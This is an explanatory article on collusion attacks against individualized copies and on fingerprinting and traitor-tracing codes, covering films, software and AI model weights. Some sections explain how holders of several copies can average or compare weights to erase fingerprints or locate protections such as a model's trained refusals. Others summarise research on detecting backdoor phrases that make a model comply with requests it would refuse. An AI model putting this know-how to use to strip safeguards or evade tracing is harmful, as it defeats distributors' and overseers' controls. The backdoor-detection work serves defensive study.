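# Collusion attacks on individualized copies and the codes that resist them

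## Individualized copies and what several holders can do together

An individualized copy is a copy of a digital work that the distributor has deliberately made different from every other recipient's copy, though it does the same job. A few scenes of a film may be slightly brighter in one subscriber's file than in another's. Two customers may run the same program in different machine instructions, and two companies may license the same AI model with slight differences in some of the numbers inside it. In a collusion attack, several recipients compare their copies to find the differences, then combine the copies into a new one in which the differences have vanished or point to the wrong person. Since the 1990s cryptographers have worked on fingerprinting codes, which are ways of choosing the differences so that the combined copy can still be traced to at least one of the people who made it.

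### Why a distributor makes copies differ

Distributors individualize copies partly to trace leaks. The distributor places deliberate differences, called marks, in each copy and records who received which set of marks, known as the copy's fingerprint. When a copy turns up on a file-sharing site, the distributor reads the marks and looks up the recipient. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, expected much of the benefit to come before any leak, since users who know that a copy can be traced to them have a reason not to share it.

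Vendors of AI models have the same interest when they hand over the model itself instead of running it on their own servers. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recall two leaks. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days it was on BitTorrent. The French company Mistral blamed a leak of one of its models on an employee of an early-access customer. A vendor can often prove that a leaked file is its own, but Liu and colleagues point out that this only proves that somebody broke the licence. If every licensee received the same file, the vendor cannot tell from the file who leaked it.

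Individualizing copies can also make attackers repeat their work. If a million people run identical copies of a program, an attacker who learns how to disable the licence check in one copy can disable it in all of them. In *The Superdiversifier*, Jacob, Jakubowski and colleagues (2008) tried to prevent this by varying the code without changing what it computes. A tool can replace one sorting method with another, insert instructions that have no effect, or reorder blocks of code. Theirs searched for short instruction sequences equivalent to a given one. For swapping the contents of two registers (storage slots in a processor), using only four kinds of instruction and at most five instructions in a row, it found 2,426 equivalent sequences among some 8.3 million candidates. A secret key can guide the search, so that different keys produce different programs. They claim only that a break on one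 copy may not work on others, and they treat individualization as one element of protection among several.

These purposes have different requirements. For tracing, the distributor must be able to read the marks in a copy that somebody has tampered with, and the worst failure is accusing an innocent customer. Stopping an attack from spreading doesn't require reading any marks, and it fails when one attack works on every copy. A record of which customer received which brightness changes in a film does not protect against a crack of the player, and randomly varied code can't identify a leaker if nobody recorded who received each version. But both methods are vulnerable to people who hold more than one copy, because both rely on differences that a single copy does not show.

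### A toy example: three users, eight marks

Suppose a distributor marks a film in eight scenes, making the picture in each slightly brighter for a 1 or slightly darker for a 0. The string of symbols assigned to a user is that user's codeword. The table gives the codewords of three users, Alice, Bob and Carol, followed by some copies that Alice and Bob can make together.

| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
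|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix that matches nobody | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix that matches Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of Alice and Bob | 0 | blank | 1 | blank | 1 | blank | 0 | blank |

Alice and Bob begin by comparing. They subtract one film from the other and find that scenes 2, 4, 6 and 8 differ. These are the detectable positions. Scenes 1, 3, 5 and 7 come out identical, so the marks there look like part of the film, and the two have no idea that they exist. (The formal theory turns this into an assumption about what colluders can change, the marking assumption.)

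Next, they can mix their copies by choosing either Alice's or Bob's version of each detectable scene, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible films. Two of these are the copies they started with, and thirteen match nobody in the register. If they always choose the darker scene, the result is 00101000. It agrees in six of eight positions with Alice's codeword, with Bob's, and with that of Carol, who is innocent. A distributor who accuses whoever fits best would therefore find all three tied.

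The sixteenth film combines scenes 2 and 6 from Alice with scenes 4 and 8 from Bob, which gives 01111000, Carol's codeword. Her bit accuracy, the share of her fingerprint bits that match the bits in the suspect copy, is 100 percent, while Alice's and Bob's are each 75 percent. They can frame Carol this way without having seen her copy or knowing that she exists. If they choose scenes by coin flips, they will frame her one time in sixteen.

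They can also average, giving every pixel the mean of its two brightness values. A scene brightened in both copies stays bright, but a scene brightened in one and darkened in the other returns to its original brightness and loses its mark. Splicing would leave a clean but misleading bit there. Averaging leaves no bit, so a program that must read a 0 or a 1 will report noise. If Carol joins in and all three average their films, no mark cancels completely, because at least two of the three copies always agree. The marks on which the copies differ survive at a third of their strength, and the film reads 01111000 again. This time the distributor who accuses Carol is right, though Alice and Bob escape accusation. That still counts as a success by the usual standard for fingerprinting codes, because a coalition may build its copy almost entirely from one member's material, and no procedure can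 then guarantee identifying the rest.

The number of users is n, here 3, and the code length ℓ is the number of positions in a codeword, here 8. The distributor picks c, the largest number of colluders the code should withstand, and ε, the highest acceptable chance that the tracing procedure accuses an innocent user. The copy the colluders produce is called the pirate copy. A good code keeps ℓ small for given n, c and ε, because every mark takes up room in the film, the program or the model.

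Part of Carol's trouble is that the codewords have only eight positions. Suppose the distributor had chosen every bit by a fair coin flip. At each position, two colluders hold the same bit half the time, and an innocent user's bit differs from that shared bit half the time, so the innocent user's codeword is within the colluders' reach with probability $(3/4)^\ell$. That is one in ten for ℓ = 8 and about 3 in 10 trillion for ℓ = 100, so longer codewords do help against two people. For ten colluders and ℓ = 100, the same calculation gives $(1 - 2^{-10})^{100}$, or about 91 percent, because ten people will usually hold both versions of all hundred marks and can then write almost any string. They would still have to guess an innocent person's codeword to frame that person exactly, but they can also write random bits, which leaves almost no evidence against anyone in the pirate copy. Length by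 itself is therefore an inefficient defence if the distributor chooses the bits this way.

### Why averaging works on neural networks

Splicing and averaging are natural things to do to a film, but it is less obvious that they should work on an AI model. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. CFG's *Beyond the binary* describes them as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from the weights of an already trained model and adjusts them for a particular task.

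Weight averaging makes a new model whose every parameter is the mean of the same parameter in several models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) showed in *Model soups* that this often works for fine-tuned models, even though the mean of two working settings of a complicated machine usually doesn't work. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times from the same pre-trained weights, with different training settings, and averaged all 72 results. The best single model classified 80.38 percent of the images in the standard ImageNet test correctly, and the average classified 79.97 percent correctly. On five further test sets, with other kinds of images, the average scored 51.45 percent and that single model 47.83 percent. When they added a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, the average reached 81.03 percent on ImageNet.

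The usual explanation treats the loss as the height of a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with good models sitting in basins. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so models that start from one base tend to stay in one basin, and the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Training from separate random starts instead leads to disconnected regions of the landscape, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Part of the reason is that the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections doesn't change what the network computes, but it moves their weights to different positions, so averaging the result with the original network mixes unrelated quantities. *Model Merging* (2026) treats this symmetry as a primary obstacle to averaging networks trained from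 different starting points.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averaging the weights of two separately pre-trained language models produced a model that scored about 35 percent over three benchmarks, close to guessing, while single models in the same study scored 56 to 59 percent. Averaging worked when the models had instead gone through continued training from a common starting point, and it did slightly better than running the models side by side and combining their outputs. Longer fine-tuning does push models apart. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured how far the loss on the straight line between two fine-tuned models rises above the mean loss of the two ends. The rise grew with training time but stayed moderate even for heavily overfitted models. Those models used low-rank adaptation, which learns a small correction to the weights and leaves the originals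 frozen, so the result may apply less to fine-tuning that changes every weight freely.

A distributor who individualizes a model will normally start from one base and change it as little as possible, because all the copies have to do the same job. These are the conditions under which averaging works. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, observe that averaging the parameters of colluders' models takes almost no computation, and that the resulting model can either carry no registered fingerprint or point to someone who took no part. Alice and Bob could have produced either result with their film.

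### Tracing copies and tracing keys

Work on colluding customers is often called "traitor tracing", a name that comes from a related problem. Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994), in *Tracing Traitors*, asked how to find the source of a leak when many parties have access to sensitive data. Their best-known setting is pay television. The provider broadcasts one encrypted signal, and each subscriber has a decoder with personal decryption keys. A traitor is a subscriber who passes keys on, and a pirate decoder is a device built from such keys. Naor and Pinkas, in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, explain that the main concern here is leaked keys, because they are short and easy to sell, while running a pirate broadcasting station is expensive and risky.

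Giving every subscriber one unrelated key would make tracing trivial, but the provider would have to send each of them a separate encrypted message. The encyclopedia entry *Tracing traitors* describes how the basic scheme of Chor and colleagues avoids this with a table of random keys that has ℓ rows and 2c² columns. Each subscriber gets one randomly chosen key from every row. The provider encrypts the programme under a fresh key, splits that key into ℓ shares, one per row, and encrypts each share separately under every key in its row. A decoder needs every share, and therefore a key from every row. If at most c traitors supplied the keys, at least one of them supplied ℓ/c or more, while an innocent subscriber's keys match those in the decoder in only ℓ/(2c²) rows on average. The provider accuses the subscriber with the most matches. The entry sets ℓ at c² log n, where n is the number of subscribers.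 With a million subscribers, c = 3 and logarithms to base two, the table has about 180 rows. At least one traitor then matches the decoder in 60 or more rows, and an innocent subscriber matches it in about 10 on average.

Key tracing resembles fingerprinting in that colluders mix what they hold position by position. But traitors who leave out a row end up with a decoder that does not work, whereas a film with an erased mark still plays. Key tracing also does not require hiding marks in the content. It cannot follow the content once somebody has decrypted it, though, which marked copies can. However, Naor and Pinkas calculate that using the Boneh–Shaw marking scheme to hand out keys would require c⁴ times as many keys per user as the most efficient scheme of Chor and colleagues. The terms have since come to overlap, and Fei and colleagues use "traitor-tracing codes" for codes that identify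 colluders from marked images, with no decryption keys involved.

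## Comparing copies to find a protection

Alice and Bob compared their films to hide who had leaked them. People with several copies can also compare them to find a protection, which is anything the distributor builds into a copy to stop its holder from doing something. Examples are a program's licence check and a language model's trained refusal to answer certain questions. If the distributor hides the protection in different places in different copies, the differences between the copies may reveal where it is.

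Printed logarithm tables had the same weakness. People fingerprinted them hundreds of years ago by putting errors in them, according to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010). Finding the errors in a single table meant recomputing the logarithms, but someone with several tables could compare them and correct the entries that differed, provided the errors were sparse and random. Comparison would not reveal an error that appeared in all of the tables, so that error would stay.

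### The argument and its arithmetic

The case against hidden, per-copy protections rests on three premises:

1. The copies line up, so that an attacker can set each position in one copy against the same position in the others. A position might be an entry in a table, an instruction in a program or a weight in a neural network.
2. The protections sit in different places in different copies.
3. Every position has an ordinary, unprotected value, which appears in any copy that has no protection there.

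If all this is true, the differences expose the protections, and a majority vote at each position restores the ordinary value almost everywhere.

Suppose that each copy has protections at a random 10 percent of its positions, independently of the other copies, and that a protection at a given position looks the same in every copy that has it. With three copies, the chance that all of them have a protection at the same position is $0.1^3$, or 0.1 percent. Everywhere else at least one copy shows the ordinary value. The three copies visibly disagree at 27 percent of positions. A vote goes wrong where two or three of them have the protection, which happens with probability

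$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

So the vote leaves 2.8 percent of positions protected, and more copies reduce that further.

| Copies compared | Positions where no copy shows the ordinary value | Positions still protected after a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.3% |

An attacker who can recognise the ordinary value on sight doesn't need to vote. They can get from the last column to the middle one by taking that value wherever any copy has it. Even two copies are useful this way, although a vote between two copies ties wherever they differ.

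Spacing the protections out so that no two copies share one would make the problem worse, because a vote among three copies would then remove every protection. Using more protections helps somewhat. If each copy has them at 30 percent of positions, a vote among seven copies still leaves 12.6 percent of positions protected. At 50 percent, a vote doesn't reduce the share of protected positions, which stays at half however many copies take part. The same is true of codewords chosen by fair coin flips, where neither symbol is the ordinary one. But protections usually make a product slower, larger or lower in quality, and few distributors will want them in half of it.

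Attackers do not always need the ordinary value. *NCorr-FP* (2025) describes a substitution attack on fingerprinted datasets in which the colluders keep the values that match across their copies and replace the others with values that none of them received. A dataset with some wrong entries may still be useful, but a program with arbitrary instructions will probably crash, so anyone attacking a program this way needs to know what belongs there.

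### Lining up two programs

Comparing copies also works only if the attacker can tell the protections from any other differences, so a distributor can try to hide them among such differences. *Security of mobile agents* considers programs that travel from one computer to another and carry a different mark for each host. Dishonest hosts can locate a mark in the code by comparing their versions. A mark in the input data is harder to find because the data normally differ from host to host.

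Software vendors can create such innocent differences on purpose by generating a differently arranged program for each customer or release. Security updates provide the easiest way to measure how much this hinders comparison. Attackers routinely compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it repaired, then attack people who have not yet installed the update. In *Protecting your software updates*, Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere ran this attack on four updates whose real changes they knew. One update added a check for an integer overflow in the compression program bzip2, and another lowered a buffer length from 30 to 29. They measured how much of the program an attacker using comparison tools could skip and still find the relevant instructions.

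On ordinary code, the tool BinDiff could discard more than 99.98 percent of the irrelevant instructions in three of the four cases. It missed the change from 30 to 29, which a rival tool found. The researchers then used each program's source code, from before and after the update, to generate randomly varied versions, and ran 3,200 comparisons on them. With the right settings the tools still found everything relevant, but they could discard only about 90 percent of the code. Coppens and colleagues report that this left a hundred times as much code to inspect as before.

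That delays an attacker but does not stop one. At the milder of two settings, the programs grew by 20 percent and ran 20 to 39 percent slower, and the update files typically became ten to a hundred times larger. The stronger setting added little protection. An attacker might also rewrite both versions in a standard form before comparing them. Coppens and colleagues doubted anyone could do this completely, but they did not test it. They compared successive releases of one program, so their figures apply only indirectly to two customers' copies of the same release.

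According to *ΔBreakpad* (2017), copies of a program need to differ in their code, because changing only the embedded data does not give strong protection. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) reports that random obfuscation kept comparison tools from automatically matching corresponding pieces of two versions.

Comparing copies is usually easier for an attacker when the copies are neural networks. Two models fine-tuned from the same base have the same layers in the same order, and each weight in one corresponds to the weight in the same position in the other. Models trained from separate random starts do not correspond in this way. A distributor can deliberately alter the copies so that combining them produces a model that does not work, as Fei and colleagues do with image generators.

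### Selling every buyer a different classifier

A distributor can defeat comparison by putting the same protection in the same place in every copy, so that the copies don't differ there. But whoever gets past the protection in one copy can then get past it in all of them, which individualizing the copies was supposed to prevent. Experiments with image classifiers show that the same problem occurs even when the copies differ, because they still have so much in common.

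*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario in which a seller supplies a classifier to many buyers, and one buyer wants to fool another's copy. The dishonest buyer looks for an adversarial example, an image that the classifier gets wrong because of a change so small that it should not matter. The search may take ten thousand queries or more, so the buyer searches on their own copy and shows the victim only the result. If the copies are identical, an image that fools one always fools the other. In the paper's example, the buyer alters a road sign that the victim's self-driving car will pass.

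The seller's defence is to add a private component to each copy. Apart from a rescaling, the scores that buyer i's copy gives to an image x are

$$M_i(x) = M(x) + R_i(x),$$

where M is the original classifier and $R_i$ depends on a secret key for that buyer. The private component puts steep bumps and holes into scores that would otherwise vary smoothly. A search for an adversarial example tends to end at one of these "attractors", and the victim's copy has them in other places.

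Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks on two image collections, one of animals and vehicles and the other of German traffic signs. When they trained each copy separately from scratch, between 5.4 and 27 percent of the adversarial examples found on one copy also fooled another. With the better of two attractor designs, the range was 0.5 to 9.2 percent. Accuracy on normal images fell from 96.3 to 94.5 percent for the animals and vehicles, and by half a percentage point for the signs. Training another copy took over an hour and the copy used 78 megabytes of storage, whereas a new set of attractors used 2 kilobytes and needed no training.

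They then let several buyers collude. The colluders average the scores that their copies give to the same image. For k copies built on one original, the average is

$$M(x) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(x).$$

As more copies are averaged, their private components partly cancel while the original stays at full strength, so averaging works much like a majority vote. The colluders searched for images that fooled the average, kept those that also fooled each of their own copies, and tried them on a victim's copy. The attack's success rate rose gradually with the number of copies but stayed below the rate for separately trained copies without attractors.

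In this test the researchers had also trained the underlying classifiers separately, so nobody could have matched up their weights neuron by neuron. The attack worked anyway, because it compared the copies' answers to the same image, and answers line up whether or not the weights do. (The researchers assumed that the colluders had already reverse-engineered their copies, which is more than a buyer who can only submit images would have. They called the test preliminary.)

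Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, attacked 10,000 images and, for each success, calculated how much of the change in the correct class's score came from the original classifier and how much from the attractors. Most successful attacks with a single copy worked mainly on the attractors, but the attractors' contribution shrank with eight copies as the colluders found more of the original classifier's weaknesses, which every buyer's copy shares. The success rate rose linearly with the number of copies, and the researchers expected, by extrapolation, that it would eventually reach 100 percent.

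To fix this, Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the attractors with the gap between the two highest class scores, making them strong where the gap is small or very large and weak in between. The averaging attack's success rate now levelled off at about 15 percent, even with forty copies, and accuracy on the animals and vehicles rose slightly, to 95.1 percent. A second attack kept the image adversarial for every colluding copy throughout the search. Its success rate rose more slowly than under the old scheme, but the attack could handle only ten copies for one collection and eight for the other, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the rate was levelling off.

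The 15 percent figure is therefore the result of one attack, and a better attack might do better. Neither attack accounted for the new weighting. The researchers argue that a search designed to avoid the attractors would get stuck where the attractors are weak, without reaching another class, but they report no test of this.

### Protections spread over the whole model

The arithmetic of voting assumes that a protection has a position, and in a neural network it may not have one. Fine-tuning can change a great many weights by small amounts. If a distributor fine-tunes every copy separately, two copies may differ at almost every weight, and a list of the places where they differ is then no help. The pattern of the differences can still give something away. If $W_0$ stands for the weights of the base and $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for the changes made for Alice and Bob, then subtracting one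 copy from the other gives

$$(W_0 + \Delta_A) - (W_0 + \Delta_B) = \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

The billions of numbers that the copies have in common drop out, and only the changes are left.

Research on fine-tuned language models suggests that such changes are often readable. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its fine-tuned version. For two matrices per layer, they used singular value decomposition to break the difference into a sum of simple directions ordered by size, and kept the twenty largest from each. As the model processed text, they measured how closely its activations, the intermediate numbers it computed, lined up with these directions. They used ordinary chat messages to set the normal range and flagged anything outside it.

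They tested this on models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In nine set-ups, the method caught 93 to 100 percent of uses of the phrase on first encounter, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of normal inputs. Three of these set-ups fine-tuned every parameter, so spreading the change over the whole model did not hide it. Results were more mixed for three models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, where the method recognised 36 to 95 percent of the questions about that topic.

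This kind of monitoring detects the backdoor phrase only when somebody uses it. That may still matter to a distributor who marks a model with a trigger, a secret input to which the model gives a chosen answer. A trigger works much like a backdoor phrase, so whoever runs a marked copy might notice the distributor's test when it arrives.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations directly. They took 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as repeating false facts about baking cakes or giving risky financial advice. They fed each model and its original version 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they averaged the difference in activations over all the samples. When they translated these averages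 into words, 20 to 80 percent of the top results at the most revealing of the five positions were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning. For one of the baking models, the top results included "Culinary".

They then gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask the models five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases, while an agent without the results did so in 39 percent, even with fifty questions. The first agent got the details mostly right in 30 percent of cases and the second in 1 percent.

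The traces faded when the researchers trained on equal amounts of ordinary text and special material, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Broad tuning for chat left few or no traces. These results come from comparing a model with its base. Nobody in either study compared two customers' copies or looked for a distributor's protection. The results still suggest that a distributor who trains only one unusual behaviour into each copy will leave a readable difference. A refusal learned along with many other chat habits should be harder to pick out.

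Both methods need the base model for comparison, and a distributor may keep it secret. Secrecy does not always protect it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that an attacker can recover an unpublished base model from a few copies fine-tuned from it by low-rank adaptation, although a plain average of five copies remained far from the base model.

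### What has to survive

A distributor can trace a leak even after most of the marks are lost. If the earlier vote among three copies is repeated with 10,000 positions, and the hidden changes are marks instead of protections, each copy starts with about 1,000 marks and the voted copy has about 280. Each colluder's own copy contains about 190 of those 280, while an innocent user's copy contains about 28, because marks fall on a tenth of that user's positions at random. The distributor can easily identify all three colluders. If the hidden changes were protections, the same vote would have removed nearly three quarters of them.

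A protection must keep working at whatever point the attacker chooses. Redundant checks, any one of which stops the program, take longer to defeat. But the attacker can run the mixed copy, see that it still stops, and keep looking. Colluders who want to remove marks cannot test their copy this way, because a mark has no effect they can observe.

Tracing also fails when enough users collude. Colluders who can recognise the ordinary value will choose it wherever any of their copies has it, so a mark survives only where all their copies carry it. With three copies, about ten marks survive. An innocent user's copy has about one of those ten, so the distributor can still tell the colluders from innocent users. With seven copies, the expected number of surviving marks is 0.001, which leaves the distributor with nothing to trace.

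One way to prevent this is to hide the marks among data that the pirates need. In *The Blob*, Škorić and Michiels (2020) propose giving each pay-television subscriber a large table of random data. Some entries supply decryption keys and are the same for everybody. Others, at secret positions, carry tracing data that varies between subscribers. Subscribers who compare their tables can find the tracing entries on which they differ, but cannot tell those on which they agree from the key entries. Each broadcast reveals a few more key entries, so the operator has to issue new tables after a certain number of uses. Until then, colluders who wipe entries at random to remove the remaining tracing data will also wipe some keys, making the table they publish less able to decrypt broadcasts. The wiping does less harm to tracing. If they wipe a tenth of the entries on which they agree, the operator needs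 only about 23 percent more tracing positions to catch one of them.

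## The marking assumption and the meaning of security against a coalition

Alice and Bob could change only four of the eight marked scenes in their film, because their copies matched in the other four. Fingerprinting codes depend on limits of this kind. If colluders could rewrite every mark, any group of them could write the same meaningless string, and no code could trace them. Amiri notes in a thesis on fingerprinting that nobody can trace a forged fingerprint without some reasonable assumption about how the forgers made it. Boneh and Shaw introduced the usual assumption, called the marking assumption.

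### What a coalition can write

Write $x_i^{(j)}$ for the symbol in position i of user j's codeword. A position is undetectable for a coalition U if all its members hold the same symbol there. Under the marking assumption, any word y that the coalition writes into its pirate copy satisfies

$$y_i = x_i^{(j)} \quad \text{for every } j \in U \text{ and every undetectable position } i.$$

*Randomized Frameproof Codes* (Anthapadmanabhan and Barg, 2008) explains that colluders might leave alone whatever matches across their copies because changing the content itself might ruin it.

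That leaves open what the colluders can do at the detectable positions. Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky (2003), in *Digital Fingerprinting Codes*, separate several versions of the rule. They call the set of words that a coalition can make its envelope. In the narrow-sense envelope, colluders can only use symbols that they hold:

$$e(U) = \{\, y : y_i \in \{x_i^{(j)} : j \in U\} \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

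In the wide-sense envelope, the colluders can write any symbol of the alphabet at a detectable position. Either version of the envelope can also allow them to put an unreadable symbol, or blank, at such a position. The table counts the possible words for two colluders whose codewords differ in d positions, when each mark has q possible symbols.

| What they can write where they differ | Number of words | q = 2, d = 4 | q = 3, d = 4 |
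|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol that one of them holds | $2^d$ | 16 | 16 |
| Any symbol | $q^d$ | 16 | 81 |
| A symbol that one of them holds, or a blank | $3^d$ | 81 | 81 |
| Any symbol, or a blank | $(q+1)^d$ | 81 | 256 |

Colluders who splice their films together can produce the copies in the narrow-sense envelope, and averaging the films adds blanks. The wide-sense envelope applies to colluders who have worked out how the distributor makes a mark and can make new ones.

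With binary marks the narrow and wide versions are the same, because colluders who differ at a position hold both symbols. Blanks don't help the colluders, because the distributor can read every blank as a 0 and get a copy that the colluders could have made without blanks. Barg and colleagues conclude that all four versions are equivalent for binary codes. With more than two symbols, reading blanks as 0s still works in the wide sense but fails in the narrow sense, because 0 may be a symbol that none of the colluders held at that position.

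### Programs, compressed video and misread bits

The marking assumption suits software fairly well, because an arbitrary change to a program will probably break it. The developer can add an integrity check that stops the program if the code has changed. If the check also covers the marks, it will stop most mixtures of two legitimate copies.

Anthapadmanabhan and Barg study a system of this kind. Whenever a user starts the program, a validation algorithm checks the copy's fingerprint, and the program runs only if the fingerprint is a valid codeword. Colluders then have to reproduce another user's entire codeword, so the distributor needs no tracing procedure and accuses the user whose codeword is in the pirate copy. The codes can also be shorter. Telling a million users apart takes 20 bits, which at the rates Anthapadmanabhan and Barg give for very long codes means about 40 positions against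 two colluders and 80 against three. The tracing codes they cite would need about 80 and 240. But the scheme fails if the colluders remove the validation step. They could then also rewrite the program in equivalent instructions, as Jacob and colleagues' tool did, and destroy marks they never found.

The assumption is harder to defend for video than for software, because video tolerates small changes. Recompressing a film alters nearly every pixel slightly, and the film still plays. Colluders can do this without knowing where any mark is, and may damage marks on which all their copies agree. According to *Error- and Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (Guth and Pfitzmann, 1999), Boneh and Shaw's method assumes that such errors do not occur, which most watermarking schemes cannot guarantee.

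The distributor could repeat each mark and take a majority vote, but this uses a lot of room. Suppose compression flips each mark independently with a probability of 10 percent. For a code with a thousand positions, the distributor would have to place every mark 17 times to bring the chance of misreading even one position down to about 1 percent. Guth and Pfitzmann instead built the tolerance for errors into the code, and later codes also include it.

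The program that extracts the marks can also make mistakes on an undamaged copy. At a detectable position of a binary code this does no harm, since the colluders could have written either symbol there anyway. At an undetectable position it can mislead the distributor badly. Alice, Bob and Carol all have a 1 in scene 5 of the film. If the extractor reads a 0 there, then under the marking assumption none of them, alone or together, could have made the copy, and a distributor who applied the assumption strictly would clear all three. (Whether neural networks obey the assumption is a question for experiments.)

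### Codes that prevent framing

The mildest demand on a code is that colluders cannot write an innocent user's codeword. Blackburn (2003), in *Frameproof Codes*, calls a code C c-frameproof if, for every set P of at most c codewords,

$$e(P) \cap C = P.$$

In words, the coalition can make only the codewords it already has. The film code is not 2-frameproof, because Alice and Bob could make Carol's codeword.

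A simple frameproof code gives each user a 1 in a position of their own and a 0 everywhere else. For three users the codewords are 100, 010 and 001. Alice and Bob cannot frame Carol, who has 001, because they both have a 0 in the third position and so cannot produce a 1 there. The code works against coalitions of any size, but it needs a million positions for a million users. Blackburn proves that no binary code can be shorter for the same number of users if the coalition may have as many members as the codewords have positions.

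Using more symbols helps a great deal against smaller coalitions. If any two codewords agree in fewer than ℓ/c positions, a coalition of c users cannot write an outsider's codeword. They would have to take at least ℓ/c of its symbols from one member, whose codeword would then agree with the outsider's in too many positions. Blackburn constructs such codes from polynomials. With ten positions, eleven symbols and c = 2, the construction gives $11^5 = 161{,}051$ codewords.

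A code can prevent framing without letting the distributor catch anyone. If Alice, Bob and Carol hold the codewords 100, 010 and 001, any two of them can produce 000. This frames nobody, because 000 isn't anyone's codeword, but the distributor cannot tell which pair made it.

### Codes that always identify a colluder

To trace this word the distributor would need a user who belongs to every coalition that could have written it. A code has the identifiable parent property against c colluders if such a user exists for every word that a coalition of at most c users can make. (The "parents" of a word are the codewords that the colluders mixed to make it.) Ahlswede and Cai (2006), in *Codes with the Identifiable Parent Property and the Multiple-Access Channel*, credit the idea to Hollmann, van Lint, Linnartz and Tolhuizen. Their example for two colluders is the ternary Hamming code, which has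 three symbols, four positions and nine codewords:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0112 | 0221 |
| 1011 | 1120 | 1202 |
| 2022 | 2101 | 2210 |

Any two of these codewords differ in exactly three positions. When two users mix their codewords, one of them supplies at least two of the three symbols where the codewords differ, so the result differs from that user's codeword in at most one position. No other codeword can be that close, because two codewords that each differ from the result in at most one position would differ from each other in at most two. The distributor therefore accuses the owner of the nearest codeword, who is always one of the two colluders.

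Suppose that Alice has 0000 and Bob has 0112, and they produce 0100. Alice's codeword is the only one that differs from 0100 in just one position. Her accomplice must have supplied the 1 in the second position, but 0112, 1120 and 2101 all have a 1 there. The distributor can prove that Alice took part but can't tell which of the three owners helped her.

This certainty depends on the narrow-sense rule. If Alice and Bob can write any symbol where they differ, only the 0 in the first position is fixed, so they can write 0221, the codeword of an innocent third user. If they can leave blanks, they can write a 0 followed by three blanks, as could any two of the three users in the top row. A reading error is just as harmful. If the extractor misreads 0100 as 2100, the distributor accuses the innocent owner of 2101, the nearest codeword.

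A code with the identifiable parent property is always frameproof. If a coalition could produce an outsider's codeword, that word could have come from either the coalition or the outsider alone. These two sources have no member in common, which the property rules out. Error Correction Zoo's *Identifiable parent property (IPP) code* places secure frameproof codes between frameproof codes and IPP codes. In a secure frameproof code, two coalitions with no common member can never produce the same word.

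### The majority word

Boneh and Shaw showed that no binary code with at least three users can offer this certainty if any two of them may collude. The proof uses the majority vote, the same method that removed protections in the previous section.

Any three codewords x, y and z from a binary code have a majority word m, whose symbol in each position is the one that at least two of them have there. Such a symbol always exists because the code uses only two symbols.

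The owners of x and y can write m. Wherever x and y agree, their shared symbol is the majority symbol among x, y and z, so m has it too, and the pair leaves it unchanged. Wherever x and y differ, the position is detectable and the pair holds both symbols, so they can write whichever one m has. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, so all three can produce m without breaking the marking assumption.

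Now suppose that the distributor finds m in a pirate copy. Accusing the owner of x is wrong if the other two made it. Accusing the owner of y or of z can be wrong in the same way, and accusing a fourth user is wrong whichever of the three pairs is guilty. Accusing nobody lets the guilty pair go. No user belongs to all three pairs, so every possible response is a mistake in at least one case. ∎

The proof holds for codewords of any length, so a longer code doesn't help. In the frameproof example, the majority word of 100, 010 and 001 is 000, which the distributor couldn't trace.

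A similar argument shows when more symbols can help. With q symbols, at least two of any q + 1 codewords must have the same symbol in each position. Any q of the q + 1 users can write the word made of these repeated symbols, because leaving out one user still leaves someone who holds the symbol needed in each position. No user belongs to every such group, so identifying a colluder with certainty requires more symbols than colluders, unless there are very few users. The ternary Hamming code works against two colluders but not three.

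### Secret codewords and a small chance of error

To write the majority word, Alice and Bob need to know the third user's symbol wherever their codewords differ, because each symbol has one vote there and the third user's breaks the tie. If they don't know that user's codeword, they have to guess each of those symbols. With 50 detectable positions, they will guess them all correctly about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

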